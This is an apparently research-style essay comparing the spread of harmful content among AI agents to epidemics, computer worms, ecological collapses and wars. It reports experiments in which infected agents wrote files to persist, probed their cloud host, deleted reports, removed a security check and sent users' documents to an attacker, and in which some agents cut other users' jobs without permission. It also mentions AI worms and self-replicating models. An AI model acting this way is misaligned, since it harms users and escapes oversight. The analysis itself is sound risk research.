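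The closest thing ordinary software has to a vaccine is a patch, an update that closes the hole an attack uses to get in. But *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that harmful content can spread between agents without any flaw in their code. It exploits their ability to follow instructions, using permissions they are supposed to have. Developers can't simply remove that ability, because it is what makes agents useful.

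Other protections can still work well. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete immunity. A filter in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. A provider can add a warning or filter for all its customers in a day, whereas vaccinating a country takes months. An outbreak shrinks if more than 1 − 1/R of all agents, chosen at random, are protected, which means a little over half when R is 2 and more than 95% when R is 21.

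It is harder to know whether a model is immune in the first place. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 test jobs to find content that spread reliably among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. It stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, but Luna had looked about equally resistant at a similar stage. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker ran out of money.

How far an epidemic spreads also depends heavily on how similar the hosts are. Irish farmers in the 1840s mostly grew one variety of potato, which they propagated from pieces of older potatoes. As a result, the plants were genetically almost identical, and a blight that could kill one could kill nearly all of them. Agents that run on the same model are similar in the same way.

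Suppose some content would have an R of 3 if every agent used model A, and that it can't infect agents on other models. If 80% of agents use model A, R is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and about 88% of those agents catch it, which is 70% of all agents. If only 30% use model A, R is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. A variety of models can therefore prevent an epidemic altogether, though variety did less to prevent market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

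That example overstates how much variety helps, though, because some content works on many models. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the AI-welfare message caught on in teams using different companies' models. Each team used only one model, so the experiments don't show how easily a message passes from one model to another. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can affect each other through persuasion as well as through technical connections. If persuasion is contagious enough on its own, dividing the technical network into separate parts doesn't limit the outbreak.

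### Why reach does not determine harm

So far, epidemics are a good match for how content spreads among agents. Agents have contacts, pass on content with a measurable probability and stay infectious until something stops them, and an equation for diseases predicts roughly how many agents catch the content. But death tolls also depend on how dangerous the disease is, so a count of infected agents is not equivalent to a count of deaths.

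Even among diseases, the number of people infected is a poor guide to the harm done. The 1918 flu infected roughly 500 million people and killed tens of millions. The 2009 swine flu probably infected more people, around a billion, but killed a few hundred thousand at most.

Losses vary even more among agents, because they depend on what each agent controls. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a message about whale conservation, the infected agents spent their time discussing whales and planning software to translate whale song. In the trials with the AI-dominance message, agents often wrote files to help it persist, but the most serious action, probing the cloud system they were running on, occurred in only 1 of 20 trials. The agents in OpenAI's simulations did more damage. According to Cross, one deleted a folder of reports and another removed a security check from some software. In the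 document experiment, 96–100% of infected assistants also sent their users' documents to the attacker.

A made-up example shows how uneven the losses could be. Suppose that content infects a million agents and costs the owner of each an average of $10 in wasted time, for a total of $10 million. Now suppose that one in a thousand of these agents can make large payments, and that each of those loses $1 million. The total rises to about $1 billion, with 99% of it coming from 0.1% of the agents. The size of the loss depends far more on whether the infection reaches those thousand agents than on how many it infects overall.

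Most infected agents would probably cause far less harm than a human death does. But a disease kills at most one person per host, while a single infected agent that controls a hospital's drug orders or a city's water treatment could kill many.

Content can also change as it spreads. In a second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, so the message survived only in their files. A message about American dominance gradually turned into one about the agents' dependence on the Linux operating system. In cases like this, the message became less and less harmful but kept spreading just as well. Such drift makes severe epidemics somewhat less likely, although some messages led agents to copy them word for word, which prevented it.

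### Computer worms as a closer precedent

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Worms spread by the same steps as diseases, but their hosts are machines that people can repair, so they are a closer match for infected agents than influenza is. These are rough figures for some of the worst:

| Worm | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
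| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Tens of millions of computers | About $10 billion |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours | About $2.6 billion |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 computers, most within 10 minutes | About $1 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 150 countries | About $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in dozens of countries, above all Ukraine | About $10 billion |

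The costs are uncertain because they consist mostly of lost working time, which nobody records systematically. MyDoom, a worm from 2004, is often said to have cost $38 billion, but it is unclear how anyone could have calculated that figure.

Slammer and NotPetya show the difference between reach and severity. Slammer was the fastest worm of its time, and the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. It did nothing except copy itself, so the damage came from clogged networks. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but an unpatched computer could catch it again within minutes, much as an AI assistant can be reinfected by rereading an infected document. NotPetya made data permanently unreadable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and put its loss at up to $300 million.

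Patches were available before Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya struck, in Slammer's case for six months. The worms spread because many organisations had not installed the patches. The one-sentence warning that protected agents so well in the laboratory may likewise work less well in practice, because it protects only the agents whose owners use it.

AI may also make worms harder to stop. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes a cheap prototype worm that uses AI to make decisions human hackers would normally make. A traditional worm relies on one or a few known holes, so patching them can end the outbreak, but a worm that looks for a different way into each machine would survive any single patch. Experts disagree about how worried people should be. Anthropic researchers have also warned that small AI models could clone themselves onto internet-connected devices such as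 smart TVs (CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*). The agent itself would then multiply, so the number of hosts would no longer depend on how many agents people had chosen to run.

Judging by the record so far, computer worms do at most roughly $10 billion in damage, about 0.01% of the world's yearly output, and few if any deaths are clearly due to them. These figures reflect what computers controlled at the time, and even then WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

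### Death tolls and the dispute over the worst cases

Human epidemics imply a far higher bound. The ranges for the two older epidemics come from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), and the COVID-19 figure is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

| Epidemic | Deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 75–200 million | 19–51% |
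| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5.6% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | About 15 million | 0.2% |

The share for 1918 given here uses the world population at the time, about 1.8 billion. Cirillo and Taleb's own share would be lower because they divide by 2.3 billion. The upper estimate for the Black Death is doubtful because records from outside Europe and the Middle East are sparse.

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They fitted a power law to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and found a tail exponent of about 0.62, lower than any of the estimates for blackouts. When the exponent is below 1, the largest event dominates the total, so the average of past events can't be used to predict future ones.

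An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so death tolls can't follow a true power law indefinitely. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls to remove this upper limit, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. They got an expected toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. They also argue that planners should not rely on standard epidemic models to prepare for the worst, because small errors in the inputs compound. In the final-size equation, for example, mistaking an R of 1.3 for 1.1 cuts the predicted share of people infected from 42% to 18%.

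Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they left out up to seven epidemics. These checks show that errors in old records matter little, but they don't show that a power law is the right curve. The estimate is also imprecise because only about 25 epidemics are above the threshold. Its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the exponent could be above 1.

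Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a truncated log-normal fits about as well as a power law. In a truncated log-normal, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve cut off at the lower end, here at 1,000 deaths. The power law, fitted to epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, had an exponent of 0.344. Corral also drew 72 random numbers from the log-normal and applied Cirillo and Taleb's graphical tests to them. The results looked much like those for the real epidemics, so the tests can't distinguish the two curves with so little data.

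The exponent also rises with the threshold, as it would for a log-normal but not for a true power law. Still, a power law is good enough for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, and these matter most for a bound. The choice of curve makes a real difference for epidemics larger than any on record. Under Corral's log-normal, epidemics with over a billion deaths are about 6 times rarer than those with over 100 million. Under a power law, they are about 4 times rarer with an exponent of 0.62 and about twice as rare with 0.344.

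Corral seems right that the data don't settle the matter. Even if they did, neither curve would apply to AI agents, because the death tolls depend on both how far each disease spread and how often it killed, and only spread has a parallel among agents.

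## Ecological collapses: depletion and loss of key species

Ecological collapses often do more lasting damage than epidemics, because what is lost may never come back. Ecologists use "collapse" for at least three processes: people take more from a stock than it replaces, a web of many species becomes unstable, or the loss of one species causes the loss of others. These processes have different causes, so one may occur among AI agents without the others.

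### Overuse of a shared stock

A fish stock grows slowly when few fish are left to breed, and slowly again when the fish crowd their habitat. The simplest description of this is logistic growth. Let N be the size of the stock, K the largest stock the habitat can support, and r the growth rate when the stock is small. Each year the stock adds

rN(1 − N/K).

This is largest when N is K/2, where it equals rK/4, the maximum sustainable harvest. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the maximum is 100 tonnes a year. A fleet that takes 110 tonnes every year will eventually wipe out the stock, whatever its initial size.

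A smaller harvest isn't always safe either. At 75 tonnes a year, growth matches the catch when the stock is either 250 or 750 tonnes. Any stock above 250 tonnes moves towards 750 and can stay there indefinitely. But if a bad winter pushes the stock below 250, the same catch exceeds growth, and the stock shrinks to nothing. A fleet can therefore destroy a stock by continuing to take the same catch it took safely for decades.

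The best-known real case is the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign factory trawlers worked the area, and then fell steeply. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977, but in the 1980s its scientists overestimated how many cod were left. They relied partly on how much trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high as the stock shrank because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups that crews were good at finding.

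Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. By the mid-1990s, the stock of breeding fish was roughly 1% of its level in the early 1960s. Unusually cold water probably contributed to the decline, though experts disagree about how much. The government had planned to reopen the fishery after two years but kept it closed until 2024.

### Whether AI agents overuse what they share

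*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, unless fewer than 5 tonnes are left, in which case the fishery collapses permanently. Like logistic growth, this rule gives a maximum sustainable catch, which is 50 tonnes a month, or 10 per agent.

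The GovSim test lasts 12 months and has equivalent versions with a pasture and a polluted river. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53% of runs, and most models never did. The weakest models used up everything in the first month, which earned each agent 20 units, when restraint would have earned it 120 over the year. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a norm, the survival rate fell to 33%, but this was a difference of only three runs, from 8 out of 15 to 5.

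Those models are long out of date. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models, most of them small or mid-sized, and made it harsher by requiring each agent to obtain 7 units per round to survive. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35 in total, the group got through 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5% of runs. When the agents could vote on binding rules, the figure was 75%, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

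When the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, too few for five agents, the survival rates were 0% without rules and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed expelling someone so that the rest could live, but they usually voted against it. In a controlled comparison, they approved the same expulsion rule on 8% of ballots when it named the victim and on 55% when it postponed the expulsion to a later crisis. Many people would also refuse to vote a colleague out, so this is not obviously a defect in the agents. But it shows that a group can lose its stock even when it understands the danger and knows a remedy.

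A third experiment tests the rK/4 limit directly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that regrows logistically. The agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round beyond what they could supply themselves. The researchers kept this need fixed and changed r. The agents preserved the reserve when rK/4 was 13.75 or 11, but agents from all three model families ran it down when rK/4 was 10 or 9.17. At 9.17, the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below its most productive level, depending on the family.

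The agents could have avoided this by switching off flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish players would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round's service at 95% of the current round's. At 90%, such players would deplete it slightly more than the agents did. The depletion therefore looks more like a result of short-sightedness than of selfishness. However, the agents could not talk to each other or see past withdrawals, which made restraint harder than it would be in many real settings.

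Inequality seems to make overuse worse. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often when power was unequal.

### Shared computing is not a fishery

In practice, agents mostly share things like computing budgets and calendars. In one overnight-budget scenario that Paliskara and colleagues tested, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) but a budget of only 100 million. Across all 25 scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work overall, but harmed the users whose jobs the agents had cut.

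In another setting, the agents of four users had to get software fixes tested and approved before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all the fixes. Separate Opus 5 agents delivered 81% of the achievable value, against 92% for a single agent, because they didn't put the most valuable fixes first. Adding a lead agent, telling everyone the order of priority and dropping the last fix at the start raised the team's result to 97%.

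A third group of agents had to place a shared food order or make a booking, and one user had a special request. In 94–99% of runs that reached a final order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the message in view in only 47–67% of them. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded. Rerunning them without the block fixed 45%, so the block accounted for only part of the improvement.

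Agents can also use too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. All nine saw the same evidence that the larger service had room. When all nine chose it, the smaller one sat idle and they completed six jobs instead of eight.

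All this is waste rather than depletion, because an overnight computing budget refills the next day no matter how much the agents used. One bad night therefore doesn't make the next one worse. A collapse like that of the cod can happen only if a stock's regrowth depends on how much of it is left.

Human knowledge could be such a stock. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People maintain the general knowledge by making an effort to learn, and AI that gives good answers changes their incentive to do so. According to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the research, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI agents leave them worse off.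 If general knowledge drops below a threshold, people have less reason to learn and it drops further, as the fish stock does below 250 tonnes.

The model doesn't show where the threshold is or whether any real community is near it. Experiments provide good evidence that AI agents sometimes overuse a renewable stock, but there is much less evidence that they depend on one they could exhaust.

### Instability from complexity

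In 1972 Robert May showed in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* that randomly assembled systems become less stable as they gain species and links. For much of the 20th century, ecologists had tended to believe that ecosystems with many species and links were the most stable.

Suppose there are S species, each of which would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance if it were alone. (S is not the severity of a failure here.) Any given species affects any other with probability C. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, measured relative to how fast a species recovers by itself. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable if

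s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if s√(SC) is above 1. The reason is roughly that each species feels the effects of about SC others. Some push its numbers up and some push them down, so they partly cancel, and their combined force grows only as the square root of SC. Once that force is greater than the species' own tendency to recover, small disturbances grow.

For example, let s be 0.3 and C be 0.1. With 100 species, s√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and the system is stable. With 200 species, it is 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, and the system is unstable. The threshold is about 111 species.

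An unstable system might lose all its species, lose a few and settle down, or fluctuate without losing any. May's condition therefore gives neither an estimate of how much harm an instability would do nor a bound on it.

The condition also depends on how the effects are arranged. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) kept the strengths random but matched the effects that two species have on each other. If one species in every pair gains and the other loses, as with predators and prey, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75. If the species in some pairs help each other and those in the rest harm each other, the limit falls to about 0.61. In the example above, the largest stable system would have about 840 species with only predator-prey pairs, but about 41 with this mixture of mutual help and competition.

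Field data don't follow the simple rule. *No complexity-stability relationship in natural communities* (2013) found that the number of species, the share of possible links that exist and the variation in their strength did not affect the stability of real food webs, but their non-random structure mattered a great deal. Thorne (2026), which borrows May's title *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, uses a different mathematical method to study such structures. By one of its tests, large effects between predators and prey don't harm stability if the two sides are balanced well enough. Thorne suggests asking which structures keep large systems stable, rather than whether size makes them unstable.

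AI agents probably fit May's assumptions even less well than species do, because a larger population needn't give each agent more partners. If every agent deals with 10 others, SC is 10 whether there are 100 agents or a million, so adding agents doesn't bring the system closer to instability.

Another difference makes agents look less safe. May assumed that the effects average to zero, but agents that run on the same model could push each other in the same direction. Suppose 200 agents have about 20 partners each, and every effect has a strength of 0.06. If the effects have random signs, s√(SC) is 0.06 × √20, or about 0.27, far below the limit. If the agents imitate each other, so that every effect is positive, they add up to about 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, and the system is unstable.

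Real agents also don't connect at random, because a few large platforms and coordinating agents deal with many of the others. Owners can change an agent's instructions or partners within minutes, while May's calculation treats the links as fixed. Nobody seems to have measured s for a real population of agents. For now, May's condition mainly helps identify what to measure, such as how many partners each agent has and how strongly it reacts to them.

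### Applying ecology to banks

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England later applied models of food webs and epidemics to the financial crisis that began in 2007. In their simplified model, a bank that fails passes its losses to the banks that lent to it. If it has many lenders, each loses less and is less likely to fail, but any later round of failures involves more banks. With fire sales, however, the shock gets stronger as more banks fail.

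Haldane and May also showed why it can be dangerous for banks to diversify in the same way. Suppose there are five banks and five unrelated kinds of asset, each with a 1% chance of a ruinous fall in value. If each bank holds a different asset, the chance that all five banks fail is 1 in 10 billion. If every bank instead holds a fifth of each asset, each bank's chance of failing drops from 1% to about 26 in 10 billion. But the banks are now identical, so if one fails they all fail, and the chance of all five failing is about 26 times what it was before.

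They recommended that the most connected banks hold more capital, that regulators encourage variety among banks, and that barriers separate parts of the system. They acknowledged that ecosystems have survived a long evolution, whereas banking is young and governments rescue its largest firms.

In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson responded with *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*. He compared the model to a paper plane, which can help explain how real planes fly but not why two passengers paid different prices for the same flight. Tiny changes in such a model's assumptions can make a stable result unstable, and in markets both the firms and their links can change instantly. Johnson wanted the model rigorously tested against financial data before anyone based policy on it. Alongside this reply, the economist Thomas Lux defended the analogy, arguing that similar networks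 may behave similarly and that economists had neglected how banks affect one another.

Haldane and May were right to focus on the largest and most connected banks. Regulators now require these banks to hold extra capital, and the case for this doesn't depend on the exact point at which a system becomes unstable. But the model could not supply reliable numbers, as Johnson argued. Even in Haldane and May's paper, extra links can weaken or enlarge a shock, depending on the kind of shock and how far it has spread.

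For AI agents too, a model from another field can suggest which providers or agents most need protection, but we would need data on agents to put a number on any bound it implies.

### Loss of a key species

In the 1960s, the ecologist Robert Paine removed a species of starfish from a stretch of shore in Washington state. Without the starfish, the mussels it had been eating crowded out other species, and the number of species that Paine tracked fell from 15 to 8. Paine called such an animal a keystone species. Its importance is out of proportion to its numbers, so a census would not have identified the starfish as one.

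Software can depend on a single small component, much as an ecosystem depends on a keystone species. In March 2016, a programmer withdrew from a public code library a package called left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, many through other people's code, and their developers could no longer build them. The library's operator restored it about two hours later.

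A widely used AI model could play a similar role. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people had complained. Providers regularly retire old models, and companies that build on them usually have months to prepare, but a court order or a serious flaw could force a provider to withdraw a model overnight. Its customers could switch to another model, but their agents might work less well because their instructions were written for the old one.

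Unlike common exposure, the loss of a keystone also harms parties that never used it directly. Suppose many shops use one service to detect fraudulent agents. If the service closed, fraud would become more profitable, and shops that had never used it would see more fraud too. Counting only the service's customers would therefore understate the damage.

The comparison with species is weakest on recovery. A provider can keep a copy of a withdrawn model and switch it back on, but nobody can do this with an extinct species. People's ability to manage without the model may be harder to restore. A company that dismissed the staff who did a job by hand could need months to replace them.

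### The dispute over thresholds

All three processes suggest that an ecosystem can look healthy until it passes some threshold and then decline quickly. Ecologists disagree about how often this happens. In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues combined 36 meta-analyses, covering 4,601 field experiments, and rarely found a threshold. They concluded that biologists should stop expecting to define thresholds for managing nature.

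*Special feature*, which introduces a set of papers on long ecological records, argues for studying ecosystems over longer periods. Sediments show that several ecosystems reorganised in response to outside changes. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* describes threshold responses as common but difficult to predict. For example, some ecosystems absorb a lot of damage with little change in how they function, so insects that kill half of a forest's trees may reduce its growth by much less than half.

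These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most field experiments are too short and too small to show a whole ecosystem changing state. Long records can show this, but researchers are more likely to study and report places where something dramatic happened. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* likewise attributes much of the disagreement to differences in scale, ecosystem and method. Thresholds probably exist in some ecosystems, but Hillebrand and colleagues seem right that we can't count on finding them in advance.

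Estimates for the whole planet are even less certain. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* mentions a proposed global limit on the loss of wild organisms, which would be crossed when somewhere between 30% and 90% of the original number remained. That range is too wide to guide policy. Anyone trying to keep an agent ecosystem just short of a dangerous threshold should expect similar difficulty and have far less data to work with.

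### What ecological collapses have cost people

The loss of a key species harms people mostly indirectly, so the harm is easy to overlook. India once had tens of millions of vultures, which ate dead cattle. In the 1990s, farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that poisons vultures, and within about a decade more than 95% of the birds were gone. Carcasses then rotted in fields and near water, where they spread disease and fed feral dogs, which can carry rabies.

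The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan compared death rates between districts that had suited vultures and districts that had not. After the vultures died out, death rates in the vulture districts rose by more than 4% relative to the others, which implies about 500,000 extra deaths between 2000 and 2005. The estimate assumes that nothing else raised death rates in the same districts at the same time. Sales of rabies vaccine and tests of water quality support the explanation that the loss of vultures caused the deaths.

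In an older and possibly deadlier case, the Chinese government ordered people in 1958 to exterminate sparrows, which eat grain but also eat insects that damage crops. Frank and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this caused nearly a fifth of the fall in harvests during the famine that followed, and nearly two million deaths. Some of those deaths occurred because the government kept taking grain from places where the harvest had failed.

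| Collapse | Loss to the ecosystem | Loss to people |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cod, closed to fishing in 1992 | About 99% of breeding fish | About 30,000 jobs |
| India's vultures, from the 1990s | More than 95% of the birds | About 500,000 deaths in five years |
| China's sparrows, from 1958 | Most sparrows in many areas | Nearly 2 million deaths |
| World Bank scenario for 2030 | Partial collapse of wild pollination, sea fisheries and native forests | 2.3% of world output a year |

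The figure the World Bank published in 2021 comes from a model, not a past event. It is also an average, and the loss in sub-Saharan Africa would be nearly 10%.

The vulture case had enormous reach but low severity, slightly raising the risk of death for hundreds of millions of people for years. Nobody could have identified most of the victims, and the estimate of their number came about two decades later. A failure among AI agents could be equally hard to see if, for instance, it made medical advice slightly worse for a large population.

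The table also shows that the ecosystem nearly always lost a much larger share than people did. Many of Newfoundland's fishers switched to snow crab and shrimp, which became more plentiful after the cod were gone and soon brought in more money than cod had. As users of the ecosystem, the fishers could look elsewhere for what it had supplied. Nearly all the cod died, and for members of an ecosystem a collapse can be total and permanent, as when a species goes extinct.

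The bound therefore depends on which of these positions people would hold in an agent ecosystem. Most people today are users, who could manage without agents, though with some losses. For them, the worst ecological precedents suggest a bound of a few million deaths, or a few percent of world output each year. If agents ran payments, food distribution and medical care, and nobody could still do this work without them, people would be closer to members. The bound would then be closer to the cod's losses than to the fishers'.

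## Wars: escalation between agents with opposed aims

In a war, at least one side intends to harm the other, or accepts that harm to get what it wants, and each side chooses its moves by predicting how the other will respond. Overfishing and blackouts are different because cod don't plan around fishing fleets and a power line gains nothing when another line fails. Depositors in a bank run also try to predict each other, but they don't profit from each other's losses, so a central bank guarantee can calm them all at once. In a war, however, an enemy looks for a way around whatever protects the other side.

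### Whether a war can be an emergent failure

The outbreak of the First World War is the best-known reason to think that even a war can be an emergent failure, which needs no faulty or malicious agent. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, so every day of Russian mobilisation made waiting more dangerous for Germany. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and its invasion of Belgium the next day brought Britain into the war.

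Each government could describe its own step as a defence against another's. On this account, none of them wanted the war that followed, which ended the monarchies of Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia. But the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), mentions an important school of historians, associated with Fritz Fischer, that thinks Germany's leaders wanted the war.

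Germany's invasion of Poland in September 1939 is a much clearer case against calling wars emergent. Hitler had ordered the armed forces to prepare for it that spring. The nearest equivalent among AI agents is a person ordering them to attack, which is deliberate misuse. But nobody planned the war that followed. Hitler misjudged whether Britain and France would fight, and he didn't intend a six-year war that ended with the occupation of Germany. A war can therefore begin on purpose and still grow through interactions that no one controls.

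### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described this kind of growth in two equations. Let x and y be what two rival countries spend on arms. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. Grievances or ambitions, g and h, push spending up even if the rival has no arms. Spending settles only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction.

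Suppose k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 10, with spending in billions of dollars. Spending stops changing when each country spends 10, because 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. If a scare pushes both countries up to 15, the rate of change becomes 15 − 30 + 10 = −5, and spending falls back towards 10.

Now let k and l be 2, and a and b be 1. If both countries start with no arms, each spends 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three. Their grievances are the same as before, but each now reacts more strongly to the other and less to the cost. If g and h were −10 instead, which would represent goodwill, the outcome would depend on the starting point. Two countries that each spent 11 would spend more and more, while two that each spent 9 would disarm completely in a little over two years. The cod model has a similar threshold.

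Richardson applied the equations to the years before 1914. The combined arms spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases fit the theory closely. But there were only four increases, and many curves can fit four points. The equations also describe spending rather than fighting, and the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without going to war with each other.

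Software has already produced an unstable case. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller apparently used a program that set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each time both programs updated, the price rose by about 27%, and it peaked at $23.7 million before somebody stepped in. Either rule would have been fairly harmless against a seller who set prices by hand.

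Nothing in the two booksellers' programs restrained escalation as a and b do. Countries that buy arms have less money for other things, but an AI agent gives up almost nothing by making another move unless its owner gives it a budget. Rivalries between agents could therefore be unstable even if the agents react to each other only moderately. A price ceiling would have stopped the escalation between the two booksellers, and such limits are easy to add if someone thinks of them in advance.

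### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Richardson's countries react mechanically, whereas Fearon assumes that leaders are rational and asks why they would ever fight, since a deal would spare both sides the costs of war. Suppose two countries are disputing $100, and a war would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if country A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a share c of the prize and B a share d, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c and p + d.

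One obstacle to such a deal is that each country has private information and a reason to lie about it. If both feel sure of winning, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength.

This is why German leaders couldn't find out in July 1914 whether Russia would fight for Serbia just by asking. Russia's foreign minister did warn the German ambassador on 21 July, and meant it. But a bluffing Russia would have said the same, and Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain a direct question, partly because he didn't want to reveal how firmly Germany was backing Austria.

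Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk because it is expensive and risky, but for the same reason it can cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

Sometimes a country can't convince an opponent of its strength without giving up an advantage. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chances of victory at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But Russia had no reason to trust Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have had to prove them by revealing the plans that made it dangerous.

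The other obstacle is that a country may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 is at stake this year and another $100 next year, and that a war this year would settle both. A would win now with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be only 0.3. After subtracting $20 for the cost of fighting, war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to A. Both countries would do better if A received $65 each year. But next year B could offer A just 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10, and A would have to accept. Even if B gave up the whole $100 this year, A would end up with only $110, so A attacks. Fearon argues that such a war happens because B can't make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later, and that B's growth doesn't cause it alone.

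### Two ways AI agents could escalate a conflict

AI agents could fight each other over their users' conflicting aims, or they could speed up a conflict between states. Past wars resemble one of these cases much more closely than the other, though people often discuss the two together.

| Feature of war | Agents of private users | Agents of rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible aims | Common | Common |
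| Hidden strength or limits | Common | Common |
| No one to enforce a deal | Rare, because courts can | Usual |
| Stronger replies to each hostile move | Seen in simple pricing programs | Seen in simulated crises |
| Allies who join in | Little evidence | Possible through treaties |
| Deaths on a large scale | Only if agents control something dangerous | Possible if leaders use armed force |

Agents that bargain for private users will hide how much their users would pay, so they will sometimes miss deals that both users wanted. But their users can sign contracts that a court can enforce, which removes most of the commitment problem. Fearon notes that legal scholars explain costly trials much as he explains wars, by the information each side hides. A lawsuit therefore seems a better precedent than a war for a fight between two companies' agents. Such fights could waste a lot of money, especially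 if agents can file complaints or outbid each other thousands of times a day.

States have no court that can reliably force them to keep an agreement. In a hypothetical case from an essay by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, two states use AI agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into networks faster, and the defending agent learns that hitting back works better than waiting. Both agents are doing their jobs, but without human supervision they could together produce escalating attacks with real-world consequences.

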